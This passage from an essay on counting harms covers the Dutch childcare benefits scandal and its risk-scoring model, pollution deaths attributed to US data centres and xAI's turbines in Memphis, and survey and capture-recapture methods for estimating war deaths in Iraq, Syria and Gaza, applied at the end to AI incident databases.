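Under double materiality, companies would have to report material harm to people even if it never led to a fine, but they would still largely decide which harms are material. The European reporting standards cover ten topics, none specifically about AI. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues finds that companies using the standards are less likely to judge harm to affected communities material than harm to workers or consumers. Requiring companies to publish particular facts, such as the number of people injured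 in each incident, would leave them less discretion.

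## Indirect victims: Dutch benefit families and neighbours of data centres

A rule that made companies publish the number of people injured in each incident would still miss most indirect victims, such as the parents of a chatbot user who died by suicide. Some indirect victims can be identified. The Dutch government has spent years finding the families of parents it wrongly accused of benefit fraud, and by the end of 2025 it had paid more than 115,000 of their children. Researchers calculate that air pollution from powering American data centres caused about 433 deaths in 2023, but nobody can identify the people who died.

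### Software and officials in the Dutch scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and it reclaims overpayments. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, describes how politicians pressed for a tougher line on fraud, until officials treated even small administrative errors as proof of it. Officials stopped the allowances of thousands of parents and demanded back the money already paid out. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

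From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier cases, and officials reviewed by hand the applications it scored as riskiest. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was discriminatory.

The model could put a family under suspicion, but officials decided what happened next. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by Statistics Netherlands (CBS), describes the rules they followed. Under an "all-or-nothing" rule, a missing signature or a partly unpaid parental contribution could mean repaying the whole year's allowance. Under an "80/20" approach, officials investigated parents in groups, which exposed innocent people to intensive checks. Parents whom officials judged guilty of intent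 or gross negligence could not get a payment plan suited to their means.

It is therefore hard to say how many of the victims were harmed by AI. The compensation scheme covers wrongful demands from 2005 onwards, so some parents lost money years before the model existed. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists the scheme's five tests for bias against an individual parent. The tests include whether officials stopped an allowance without looking at the individual case, or cut it over the slightest irregularity, but not whether the software had flagged the parent.

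Only 29% of the affected parents whom CBS studied were born in the Netherlands to parents also born there, compared with 78% of other claimants. This gap doesn't show whether the model caused the harm either, because officials' prejudices and a model that used nationality could each have produced part of it.

### From parents to children and former partners

In December 2020 the cabinet decided that every affected parent who had had at least €1,500 at stake should get €30,000. By July 2022 the compensation office had recognised more than 25,000 parents. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 who had applied, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

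Some of the increase came from more thorough assessment. About 14,740 of the recognised parents, a third of the total, had failed a quick first check and passed only after a full assessment, in which they could give their own account of events.

The ministry accepts that the affair affected whole families and set up further schemes for relatives. A child receives up to €10,000, depending on age rather than on what the child lost. The children's scheme includes foster children and children of the parent's current or former partner. Former partners who meet the legal criteria get €10,000 each, and separate payments are available to relatives of deceased parents or children.

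| Group | Main condition | Number at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Assessment of the parent's own case | 43,753 recognised |
| Children | Family tie to a recognised parent or former partner | 115,368 paid, of 122,715 known |
| Former partners | Past partnership with a recognised parent | 5,261 paid, of 8,434 applications |
| Relatives of children who died | Family tie to the child | Over 560 recognised |

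Ignoring overlaps, that makes about 165,000 people, nearly four times the number of parents. The total is still rising. *Motie van het lid Mathlouti* (Mathlouti, 2026), a parliamentary motion from April 2026, put the number of affected children at about 120,000 and criticised the government for lacking a complete and current picture of them.

The Dutch schemes also reach people abroad, whom national counts often leave out. By the end of 2025, 1,656 families in 45 countries had registered for support, though only those who had emigrated before 31 December 2021 qualified. About half of the parents receiving this support live in Belgium and a sixth in Curaçao. The same payment can be worth less abroad, because the Dutch government cannot force foreign creditors to pause their claims, and another country may count the compensation as wealth and cut a parent's welfare benefits. *Kabinet wil regels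 hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that a bill sent to parliament in October 2026 would give parents abroad the same conditions and deadlines for support as parents in the Netherlands.

The count of parents may also be too high. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 had received compensation wrongly. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, called this incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën letter, because a record that the authority wrote to a parent doesn't show whether or how the parent responded. But she also said that finding out how many parents were recognised because of missing records would require repeating every full assessment, which she refused to put families through. The size of any overcount is therefore unknown, as is the number of victims who didn't apply before the deadline at the end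 of 2023.

### Children placed in care

Some children of affected parents were also placed in care. In October 2021 Statistics Netherlands reported that 1,115 had been placed under compulsory measures between 2015 and 2020. Its later figure, for January 2015 to June 2022, was 2,090, or 3.1% of the children it could link to an affected parent. The number nearly doubled partly because the period was longer and partly because more parents had come forward.

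The justice ministry's list of 3,532 children includes every child for whom a judge authorised a placement, even one with the other parent. The list doesn't give the dates of the placements, so some may have happened before the tax authority demanded any money. The committee considers both figures too low as counts of all placements, because they leave out officially voluntary placements. Parents told the committee that they had sometimes agreed only because social workers warned that a court order would follow if they refused.

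These figures give the number of children who went into care, but not how many went because of the scandal. CBS tried to estimate a version of that second number by comparing affected families with similar ones. It studied just under 5,000 parents whom the authority had first treated wrongly between 2012 and 2018, and matched each household with another that had claimed the allowance but was not registered as affected. Matched households had the same number of children, the same country or region of origin, and similar estimated odds of being affected, given their income, family type, use of mental health care and other characteristics.

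| Households | Child-protection measure within three years |
|---|---|
| Affected | About 4% |
| Similar but not affected | About 4% |
| Other claimants in general | About 1% |

Affected families were four times as likely as other claimants to have a court impose a protection measure, but they had also been more likely to have one in the year before the wrongful demand. They were more often single parents, and 44% were in the poorest fifth of households, compared with 11% of other claimants. They were not significantly more likely to have a measure imposed than similar families. The statisticians also found no clear effect when they looked separately at low-income households, single parents and people with a migration background.

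This is good evidence against a large average effect. If the demands had doubled the risk, the first two rows would show roughly 8% and 4%. But a small effect could easily have gone undetected, because with about 5,000 households in each group, chance alone can produce a difference of around 0.8 percentage points in either direction. A true increase of half a percentage point would mean 25 more families in the sample, or about 220 if it held for all 43,753 recognised parents.

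The comparison group may also have contained victims. It excluded parents registered as affected in July 2022, but the office has recognised many thousands more since then. Because the matching picked households that resembled victims, it could have included some of these parents, and the comparison would then understate the difference between victims and non-victims.

CBS studied child protection measures in general, including supervision orders that leave a child at home, because its data did not allow it to test removals separately. It also did not know how much each parent had to repay. A demand for €50,000 could break up a family that would have coped with one for €1,500, and an average over both would hide that effect. The study didn't cover stress, illness or debt.

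The committee heard from 35 children and 64 parents in formal sessions and reached a very different conclusion. It found that, for nearly all the families it spoke to, the affair had harmed family life so badly that a child ended up in care. Its report describes Janet, a divorced mother in The Hague who had to repay €40,000 within two years. She became depressed, her son went into care, and she had no contact with him for four months.

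Interviews can show how debt led to illness, conflict and a child's removal in one family, which percentages can't. But the committee concentrated on families that had lost a child to care and had no similar families for comparison, so it couldn't estimate how many additional removals the scandal caused overall. The two findings are compatible, because the scandal could have caused removals in hundreds of families without producing a difference that a sample of this size would detect.

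Although the statistics are inconclusive, the cabinet promised in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025) to explicitly recognise the children who went into care, as a basis for an apology.

### How researchers model deaths from pollution

Nobody could draw up a similar list for air pollution. Fine particles get deep into the lungs and contribute to heart and lung disease, but these diseases also have many other causes, so a doctor can't tell which patients would have lived longer in cleaner air.

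Researchers calculate the number of deaths instead. They estimate how much pollution a source emits and use a model of the atmosphere to work out how it spreads. This gives the exposure, or how much dirtier the air becomes where people live. They then apply a formula based on studies of how death rates vary with pollution:

extra deaths = baseline deaths × (1 − exp(−b × added pollution))

Baseline deaths are the deaths the area would normally have in a year. Added pollution is in micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, and b measures how steeply the death rate rises with it.

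The numbers in this example are invented. A region has 8,000 deaths a year, and the power plants that supply a group of data centres add 0.1 micrograms of fine particles to each cubic metre of its air. With b = 0.0058, which means a death rate about 6% higher for every 10 micrograms, the calculation is:

8,000 × (1 − exp(−0.0058 × 0.1)) = 8,000 × 0.00058 = 4.6

The model therefore gives about five extra deaths a year. They would not stand out in the region's death records, because chance alone typically moves a yearly total of 8,000 up or down by about 90.

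The formula has no safe level of pollution, and for small amounts the number of estimated deaths is almost proportional to the dose. If the wind spread the same pollution over ten such regions, adding 0.01 micrograms in each, the model would still give about five deaths a year, or half a death per region, which no local official would notice.

### Estimates for American data centres

In *Health-Informed Computing* (2024), first titled *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues applied this method to data centres in the contiguous United States. They calculated the share of electricity that data centres use in each of 14 grid regions and assigned them the same share of the region's power plant emissions. They then added emissions from backup diesel generators and ran the totals through COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

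| | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Deaths | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320–546) | 2.5 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 (529–880) | 2.2 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 (947–1,576) | 2.2 |

With high growth, deaths would nearly triple in five years, even though each unit of electricity would cause slightly fewer deaths. The researchers estimate the total health cost at $6.7 billion in 2023 and between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion in 2028. The national burden is modest, at about 1.3% of the health costs of all stationary fuel burning in 2023.

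The ranges in the table mostly reflect disagreement about how deadly fine particles are. COBRA uses a b of 0.00639 for its low estimate and 0.01133 for its high one, which would give five and nine deaths in the invented region. The ranges do not cover errors in COBRA's emissions data, which reflect regulations as of May 2018. Han and colleagues warn that later changes could make a substantial difference.

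Many of the people at risk do not live near a data centre. Power plants account for 401 of the 433 deaths, and several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres in Virginia. The diesel generators on site in Virginia also harm people outside the state. They cause an estimated 13 to 19 deaths a year, and three of the ten counties with the highest cost per household are in Maryland. People in these counties have little reason to attend a planning meeting in Virginia, and probably don't know that they have anything at stake.

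### Objections to the estimate

Data centres run email, banking and video streaming as well as AI, and Han and colleagues do not separate AI's share. If AI used a quarter of the electricity in 2023 (an illustrative figure), about 108 of the 433 deaths would be attributable to it. Attributing all 433 to AI is an overstatement, though AI probably accounts for a much larger share of the growth to 2028 than of the 2023 total.

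The result also depends on which power plants' emissions the analyst attributes to data centres. Assigning them an average share of a region's emissions is a reasonable way to divide responsibility among everyone who uses the grid, but it doesn't show how much lower emissions would be if the data centres had never existed. Without them, coal and gas plants would run less while nuclear plants and wind farms would mostly keep running, so the average method could understate the effect in a region with plenty of clean power. Technology companies might argue that the estimate is too high because it gives them no credit for renewable energy they pay for elsewhere. I think it was right to leave that out, since a wind farm in Texas does not reduce air pollution in West Virginia.

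The health cost of data centres depends heavily on their location. In a simulation based on one technology company's American sites, shifting computing work between them cut the estimated health cost by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million, with almost no change in carbon emissions.

The strongest reason for caution is that AI has indirect benefits too. A hospital might use it to find a disease earlier, which would help the patient's family, just as a death harms the family left behind. An analyst who traces harm from a chatbot to a power plant to a stranger's lungs should be willing to trace benefits just as far. But subtracting one total from the other would hide who is harmed, because the patients who benefit are not the people living downwind of the power plant. Han and colleagues do not attempt this calculation and take no position on whether anyone should build data centres.

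### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In Memphis, Tennessee, the pollution comes from gas turbines beside the data centre, so its neighbours at least know that they are affected. xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building its Colossus supercomputer there in June 2024. In a letter to Elon Musk, Congressman Frank Pallone (2026) says that at least 16 turbines were in place by 12 June, without air permits. TIME later put the number of unpermitted turbines at 35.

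The mayor said that 15 turbines were running, but the programmer Simon Willison points in a blog post to thermal images in the *Guardian* that showed 33 giving off heat (Willison, 2025). The turbines also lacked equipment that would have cut their nitrogen oxide emissions from 9 parts per million to 2. xAI planned to use this equipment once it had permits. The county health department has since approved 15 turbines at the site.

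Tests of the air have produced results that seem to conflict:

| Who | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City of Memphis | Air samples on two days in June 2025 | No dangerous pollution |
| University of Tennessee | Satellite data from before and after June 2024 | Nitrogen dioxide up 3% on average, with peaks up 79% close to the site |
| University of Memphis | Model based on xAI's reported emissions | No threat to local air quality if the reports are accurate |

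The city called its results "only a snapshot in time" but also "definitive and reassuring", according to MLK50 (2025), a local news site. These descriptions contradict each other, because two days of samples might miss the peaks that the satellites detected. Critics also questioned how the city carried out the tests. The satellite figures are also weak evidence about health, because they show peaks rather than average doses and measure nitrogen dioxide, which is not the pollutant in the formula for deaths.

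Using xAI's own figures, Chunrong Jia estimated that the turbines increased fine particles by about 1%, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are true*. Later measurements in the area supported his estimate. The air already had more fine particles than the national limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, so 1% is roughly the 0.1 micrograms in the invented example. In a neighbourhood with 100 deaths a year (also an illustrative number), the same formula would give one extra death about every 17 years. Jia can therefore be right that the turbines are no great threat to the neighbourhood, even if they could shorten some lives across a wide area.

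The dispute has moved to Southaven, just over the border in Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second data centre. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, counts at least 27 without permits, and the company plans 41 permanent ones. A study released by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which opposes the turbines, estimates that the 41 would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year, and Live in the Future puts the range at $30 million to $44 million. At the average cost per death in the national estimate, that would be two or three deaths a year. No measurement could have confirmed this forecast, because the plant was not yet complete.

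Monitors run for years upwind and downwind of the turbines, together with hourly records of which turbines are on, would provide better evidence. A residents' group in Memphis has announced plans to install its own sensors, mainly in the area that includes Boxtown, a neighbourhood near the site. Neither the city nor the county had contributed any money by then, according to 512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests*.

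### Where to cut the chain

Consequences can continue almost indefinitely, so a count of losses has to stop somewhere. A child in care may leave school early, earn less and struggle as a parent, and the committee expects the damage to reach the next generation.

The Dutch government mostly uses family ties to decide whom to compensate. This rule is easy to check and spares children from having to prove their suffering to the state that caused it. But it also pays some children who lost very little and excludes a grandmother who spent her savings on her daughter's debts. Parents who claim more than the standard amounts must show that the scandal plausibly caused their losses, such as the loss of their home, and how much those losses cost them. This requirement favours families with a good lawyer and complete records over those who lost their papers in an eviction.

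Compensation can reasonably err on the side of generosity, but a count of harm from AI needs a stricter rule. It could sensibly exclude losses where nobody can estimate what would have happened without the system. By that standard, the Dutch case is weaker than it looks. The government can name more than 100,000 children, but it hasn't established how many of their parents the model picked out, so even the model's effect on the parents is uncertain. The pollution estimate doesn't identify individual victims, but it does roughly estimate the difference the electricity made.

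A later human decision is a poor reason to stop tracing harm. Judges authorised the removals of children, but another part of the state had already pushed their families into debt. Researchers who count war deaths face a similar choice over whether to include people who die of disease after fighting has closed the hospitals.

Recognised victims and modelled deaths should also be listed separately, each with its own range, because the sum of 43,753 parents and 433 estimated deaths would be meaningless. Missing data is not a reason to stop counting. Han and colleagues leave most of the supply chain out of their totals because companies publish too little about it, but people who live beside a chip factory in Taiwan breathe its emissions whether or not anyone has published the figures.

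## Disputed counts of war deaths in Iraq, Syria and Gaza

Researchers count war deaths in three main ways. The simplest is to document individual deaths. Iraq Body Count (IBC), a British non-profit project, collects press reports of violent civilian deaths in Iraq and adds information from morgues, hospitals, charities and the US military. Like the AI incident archives, it relies on passive reporting.

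A household survey starts from a sample of homes instead. Interviewers visit randomly chosen groups of neighbouring households, called clusters, and ask who has lived and died there since some date before the war. Researchers can then estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that the pre-war death rate would have produced:

excess deaths = (death rate during the war − death rate before it) × population × years

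Excess deaths include indirect victims, such as people who died because a hospital had closed or the water was dirty. Researchers can estimate excess deaths without deciding whether the war caused any particular death.

The third method compares two or more lists of the dead and uses the overlap between them to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them.

### Four counts for Iraq

*Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006), published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, gave the most disputed estimate of deaths following the US-led invasion in March 2003. It found that the death rate rose from 5.5 per 1,000 people a year before the invasion to 13.3 after it. In a population of 26.1 million, the extra 7.8 deaths per 1,000 come to about 204,000 a year, or roughly 670,000 by the end of June 2006. The researchers calculated the extra deaths separately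 for three periods and arrived at a total of 654,965.

Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization ran a larger study, the Iraq Family Health Survey, in 2006 and 2007. Its Study Group (2008), in *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006*, estimated 151,000 violent deaths over nearly the same period. Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013), including Burnham, surveyed a new sample in 2011 for *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*.

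| Count | What it covers | Sample | Period | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBC | Documented violent deaths of civilians | None | March 2003–June 2006 | 47,668 | None |
| Burnham and colleagues | Excess deaths from all causes | 1,849 households in 47 clusters | March 2003–July 2006 | 654,965 | 392,979–942,636 |
| Burnham and colleagues | Violent deaths | Same | Same | 601,027 | 426,369–793,663 |
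| Iraq Family Health Survey | Violent deaths | 9,345 households in 971 clusters | March 2003–June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Excess deaths from all causes | 1,960 households in 98 clusters | March 2003–June 2011 | 405,000 | 48,000–751,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Violent deaths at ages 15–60 | Reports on 24,759 siblings | March 2003–June 2011 | 132,000 | 89,000–174,000 |

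The 655,000 figure covers all excess deaths and the 151,000 figure only violent ones, so the fair comparison is between the two estimates of violent deaths, 601,000 and 151,000. These differ by a factor of four and their ranges do not overlap, so the two surveys do disagree. The disagreement is almost entirely about violence, since the surveys imply similar numbers of non-violent deaths, 416 and 372 a day. For the year to June 2006, Burnham's team estimated 925 violent deaths a day and the Iraq Family Health Survey estimated 126.

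The gap between IBC's 48,000 and the health survey's 151,000 has more to do with what each counted. IBC lists only civilians, while the surveys include combatants, partly because asking families whether the dead had been fighters could have endangered the interviewers.

The health survey's total also includes two large corrections. Interviewers recorded 0.80 violent deaths per 1,000 people a year, but 115 of the 1,086 clusters were too dangerous to visit. Using IBC's data as a guide, the researchers assumed that the unvisited clusters in Baghdad were four times as violent as the visited ones, and made a smaller adjustment for Anbar province. This raised the national rate to 1.09. They then assumed that families had failed to report 35% of deaths, so they divided the rate by 0.65 to get about 1.67. Debarati Guha-Sapir, an epidemiologist quoted in Science (2008), called the second correction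 "an arbitrary fudge factor".

*The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat 2024) made the two sources comparable by adding combatants to Iraq Body Count's list and removing both corrections from the health survey. The totals for mid-2006 were then 77,000 for Iraq Body Count and 73,000 for the survey. The close match is partly luck, because the survey total leaves out the most dangerous clusters and so must be too low.

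### How many indirect victims?

The surveys are much less clear about non-violent deaths. In the Iraq Family Health Survey, the non-violent death rate rose from 3.07 per 1,000 a year before the invasion to 4.92 after it. In a country of about 27 million, that rise would mean roughly 165,000 additional deaths over 40 months, slightly more than the total for violent deaths. The researchers published no such figure and warn that families may have forgotten more of the earlier deaths, which would exaggerate the increase. Burnham and colleagues found a smaller rise that could have been due to chance.

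Any estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on the pre-war rate. Hagopian's team found a rate of 2.89 before the war and 4.55 during it. If they had instead subtracted the 2006 survey's pre-war rate of 5.5, the war would appear to have saved lives. Both rates need to come from the same survey so that any tendency to forget deaths affects both, though perhaps not equally.

The range of 48,000 to 751,000 is wide because the researchers compared two uncertain rates, using only 383 reported deaths in all. They also proposed adding about 56,000 deaths for households that had left the country, which would bring the total to 461,000. To get this figure, they divided 2 million emigrants by 5.34 people per household and multiplied the result by 14.9%, the share of Iraqi refugee households in a Syrian study that had lost someone. This treats every such death as a result of the war, although some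 would have happened anyway. It also counts only one death per bereaved household, which lowers the estimate.

### Objections to the 2006 survey

Burnham's interviewers recorded 300 violent deaths after the invasion, so each one stood for about 2,000 in the national estimate. A few unrepresentative clusters could therefore change the total by tens of thousands. Spagat points to a cluster with 24 violent deaths dated July 2006, just after the period the survey was meant to cover. Those 24 account for about 50,000 deaths in his reconstruction of the estimate.

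*Bias in epidemiological studies of conflict mortality* (Johnson, Spagat and colleagues, 2008) criticised the way the team chose houses. Interviewers selected a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, then a house. The objection, as Iraq Body Count (2007) explained in a presentation, is that people who live near main streets are more exposed to violence, such as bombs aimed at military vehicles.

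Burnham and his co-author Les Roberts replied in Slate that every block had an equal chance of selection, that each chain of 40 homes usually covered two or three blocks, and that most victims probably died away from home. The columnist Fred Kaplan answered that many Iraqis had no work, little fuel and good reason to avoid other sects' districts, so they may have spent most of their time near home. The bias may well exist, but it would explain the whole gap with the health survey only if the selected streets had four times the national rate of violence.

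Kaplan also thought the survey's pre-war death rate was too low, because the United Nations had estimated 10 per 1,000. Burnham and Roberts pointed out that Jordan, Iran and Syria, which also have young populations, had rates below 5.5. A higher pre-war rate would cut the estimate of excess deaths by more than half but hardly change the estimate of violent deaths, because the survey found almost no violence before the invasion.

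The most damaging criticism was about secrecy. In February 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) censured Burnham, saying he had violated its code of ethics by refusing to disclose essential facts about the survey's methods. ZNetwork (2009) called the censure "highly unusual at best" because Burnham was not a member.

Burnham had already told Science that he did not have all the details his critics wanted. To protect the people involved, he had asked the Iraqi team not to send him anything that identified interviewers or neighbourhoods. Seppo Laaksonen, a survey specialist at the University of Helsinki, responded that he would not have published national figures without such information.

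Later that month Johns Hopkins University, where Burnham worked, barred him for five years from leading research on human subjects. Participants had been promised that their identifying details would not be recorded, but many of the forms contained names. The university stood by the results, according to Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009). Stephen Soldz, the psychologist who wrote the ZNetwork article, had relied on the survey in his earlier writing but now gave up on it. He reasoned that if the team had departed from its published procedure in one important respect, it might have done so in others.

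In *Ethical And Data-Integrity Problems In The Second Lancet Survey Of Mortality*, Spagat (2010) presents what he considers evidence of fabrication. Neither AAPOR's censure nor the university's sanction was for inventing data, and Spagat says the university did not investigate that allegation.

### The case for the higher estimate

Burnham's team had reasons to expect a survey to find far more deaths than the press had reported. They knew of no war except Bosnia's in which passive reporting had captured more than 20% of the deaths that surveys found. In Guatemala, newspapers had reported over half of political killings in quiet years and under 5% in the most violent ones. If the same happened in Iraq, a press-based count would have become less complete as the killing increased.

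Interviewers had also asked for death certificates for 545 of the deaths and seen 501. Burnham suggested that people may have been less candid with the Iraq Family Health Survey because government staff conducted it. In their systematic review *Iraq War mortality estimates*, Tapp, Burkle and colleagues (2008) judged household surveys to be the best of the available studies and noted that they also gave the highest estimates.

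These are good arguments for household surveys, but two others support a lower number. The Iraq Family Health Survey had about twenty times as many clusters, which matters because neighbours tend to suffer the same bombings. Spagat reanalysed the household data from the 2011 survey and estimated 200,000 violent deaths over eight years, with a range of 140,000 to 270,000.

Spagat is not neutral, since he co-wrote the criticism about main streets and has published with members of IBC. But anyone can check his reanalysis, because Hagopian and colleagues released their data. On balance, the evidence favours a figure between about 70,000 and 200,000 violent deaths by mid-2006 over one of 600,000.

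### The air war on Islamic State

Relatives can tell an interviewer that someone died but often don't know who was responsible. In Burnham's survey, the responsible party was unknown for 45% of violent deaths. Counts of civilians killed in a particular air campaign therefore usually start from the strikes.

In 2014 a US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. By 2021 it had carried out about 35,000 strikes and acknowledged roughly 1,400 civilian deaths. Airwars, a non-profit in London, put the likely number at about 8,000 to 13,000, six to nine times as many.

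Airwars collects claims from local news, social media and monitoring groups, in Arabic as well as English, and grades the evidence for each event. The range in its death counts reflects conflicting reports, not a statistical margin of error. Airwars could overcount if another country's aircraft carried out a strike, or if a dead fighter was mistaken for a civilian. It could also miss deaths in places where Islamic State had cut off residents' phones and internet.

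For *The Uncounted*, which the *New York Times Magazine* published in 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq to avoid relying on reports. In three areas they tried to identify every strike, and they sent the coalition the details of 103. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's own figures for Iraq were 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000, or one in 157, so the rate Khan and Gopal found was 31 times as high.

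Both rates measure the share of strikes that killed at least one civilian, not the number of civilians killed. Given sampling error, the true rate for strikes like these could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, and even 13% would be about twenty times the coalition's figure. A greater uncertainty is whether the three areas resembled the rest of Iraq. They included towns and a district of Mosul, where a bomb is more likely to kill bystanders than on a desert road, so applying the one-in-five rate to all 14,000 strikes could overstate how many killed civilians.

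The coalition's way of investigating claims helps explain its low numbers. When someone reported civilian deaths, staff first looked in the military's own records for a strike at that place and time. If they found none, they generally closed the case as not credible. Khan and Gopal found that the records were incomplete and sometimes gave the wrong location, so staff could dismiss a true report. If staff found a strike, they often judged the claim from aerial video, which does not show people inside a building. They seldom visited the site or interviewed survivors.

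In September 2015, a strike on two houses in Mosul killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition published a video of the attack and described the target as a car-bomb factory. Razzo, who survived, spoke fluent English and found the video online, but he still spent more than a year trying to get the deaths acknowledged. A family that knew only a rough date and the name of a village would have had much less chance of getting that acknowledgment.

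### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

Suppose a hospital has a list of 600 people who died in a war, a charity has a list of 500, and 300 names are on both. The charity's list can serve as a test of the hospital's. The hospital recorded 300 of the charity's 500 names, or 60%. If it recorded 60% of all deaths, and 60% is 600 people, then the total is 1,000. The general formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

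Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of names they share and N is the estimated total. The two lists together contain 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different people, so an estimated 200 are on neither. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second group.

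The example also shows how a rule like the coalition's can miss deaths. An office that accepted a name from the charity only when the hospital also had it would confirm 300 of the 1,000 deaths.

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same place and period, that analysts match names correctly, and that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. The last assumption often fails. If the charity had copied some names from the hospital, the lists might share 400 names instead of 300. The formula would then give 750 deaths, although 1,000 people had died. If the charity had copied all 500 of its names, the estimate would be 600 and nobody would appear to be missing.

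Lists can also overlap too much without any copying if some deaths are easier to find than others. Suppose 500 people die in a city and 500 in remote villages, and two independent lists each record 90% of the city deaths and 10% of the village deaths. Each list has 500 names. Because both miss most of the village deaths, they share 410 names, and the formula gives a total of about 610 instead of the true 1,000.

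*Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, a study of protesters' deaths, ran into both problems. Its authors combined several lists, two of which drew on social media. With three lists, they could use a model that allows pairs of lists to depend on each other, but they had enough data for this model in only part of the period. They also acknowledge that deaths in small towns may have had no chance of appearing on any list.

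Matching errors usually push the estimate up. If the analyst misses 50 of the 300 shared names because of different spellings, the formula gives 1,200 deaths instead of 1,000. Something similar may have happened in Iraq. Hagopian and colleagues cite a comparison in which IBC had captured fewer than a quarter of the deaths in leaked US military logs. If that share reflected IBC's overall coverage, the true total would be more than four times IBC's. But IBC enters some deaths only as monthly totals from the Baghdad morgue, and nobody can match a monthly total to a particular shooting in the logs.

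### Gaza

The war in Gaza began with the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Gaza's Health Ministry publishes a running total of deaths, which includes both civilians and combatants. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, a 2025 study, reviews the dispute over this total. Some critics suggest that the ministry inflates it for political reasons, while others think it is too low because it omits indirect deaths and people missing under rubble. The paper cites three recent studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

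In January 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that 64,260 people had died of traumatic injuries in Gaza by 30 June 2024, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525. They used three overlapping lists: the Gaza health ministry's hospital records, an online form on which relatives could report a death, and obituaries on social media. The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths, so its count appeared to miss 41% of the estimated total.

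The three lists were not fully independent, because relatives supplied both the online reports and many of the obituaries. If a whole family died under one building, there might be nobody left to fill in a form or write a post, and the bodies might never reach a hospital. Such families would be missing from every list, which would make the estimate too low. But relatives who knew that a hospital had recorded a death had less reason to report it again, which would reduce the overlap between lists and make the estimate too high. The researchers used models that allow for some dependence, but no model can recover a group that is absent from all the lists.

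In June 2025, Spagat and other researchers released a household survey that provided a separate check. Interviewers had visited 2,000 households around the turn of the year. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths (range 63,600 to 86,800) by 5 January 2025, when the ministry's total was about 46,000. By this measure the ministry had missed 39% of violent deaths, close to the 41% in the earlier study. The survey did not use the three lists, so this agreement is strong evidence that the ministry's count was a lower bound. However, the survey shared a weakness with the lists, because a household in which everybody has died cannot answer questions.

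The survey found fewer indirect deaths than some people had expected. In July 2024 a letter in *The Lancet* suggested that the war's eventual toll could reach 186,000 or more, assuming four indirect deaths for each direct one, a ratio taken from other wars. That ratio was a poor guide to the first 15 months of this war, for which the survey put excess non-violent deaths at about 8,500, or one for every nine violent deaths. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the letter included deaths that might come months or years later, and hunger in Gaza worsened after the survey.

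The completeness of the ministry's data also changed during the war. *A demographic assessment of the impact of the war* covers only the last three months of 2023, partly because under-reporting became more likely as Gaza's infrastructure collapsed. A slower rise in the official total could therefore mean that fewer people were dying or that fewer hospitals could still report. None of these totals gives a separate figure for deaths in strikes where the Israeli military used AI to help choose the target.

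### Overlaps between AI incident databases

The same formula could in principle estimate how many AI incidents are missing from the news-based archives. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues counted, 2,872 were in the AIID or the AIAAIC and the rest were only in the AIM. If, for illustration, half of the 2,872 were also in the AIM, the AIM would hold 7,565 incidents and the formula would give a total of about 15,100. About 6,100 of them would be in none of the three archives.

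That estimate would probably be too low, because all three archives depend on published reports. A deepfake scandal covered by the *Guardian* is likely to appear in all of them, but a wrongful benefit decision in rural Bolivia, like the deaths in the remote villages, is unlikely to appear in any.

Incidents are also harder to match than deaths. A person dies once and usually has a name, but the archives differ in how they divide events into incidents. Missed matches would push the estimate up, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel the effect of shared sources.

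The method would work better for a narrow kind of harm with an identifiable victim and two sources that don't draw on each other. For wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match, researchers could compare news reports with public defenders' case files, matching them by name and date. They would need enough cases for the estimate to be stable. With 10 arrests on one list, 8 on the other and 4 on both, the estimated total is 20, but one more match would lower it to 16 and one fewer would raise it to about 27.

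## AI-assisted strikes and civilians abroad

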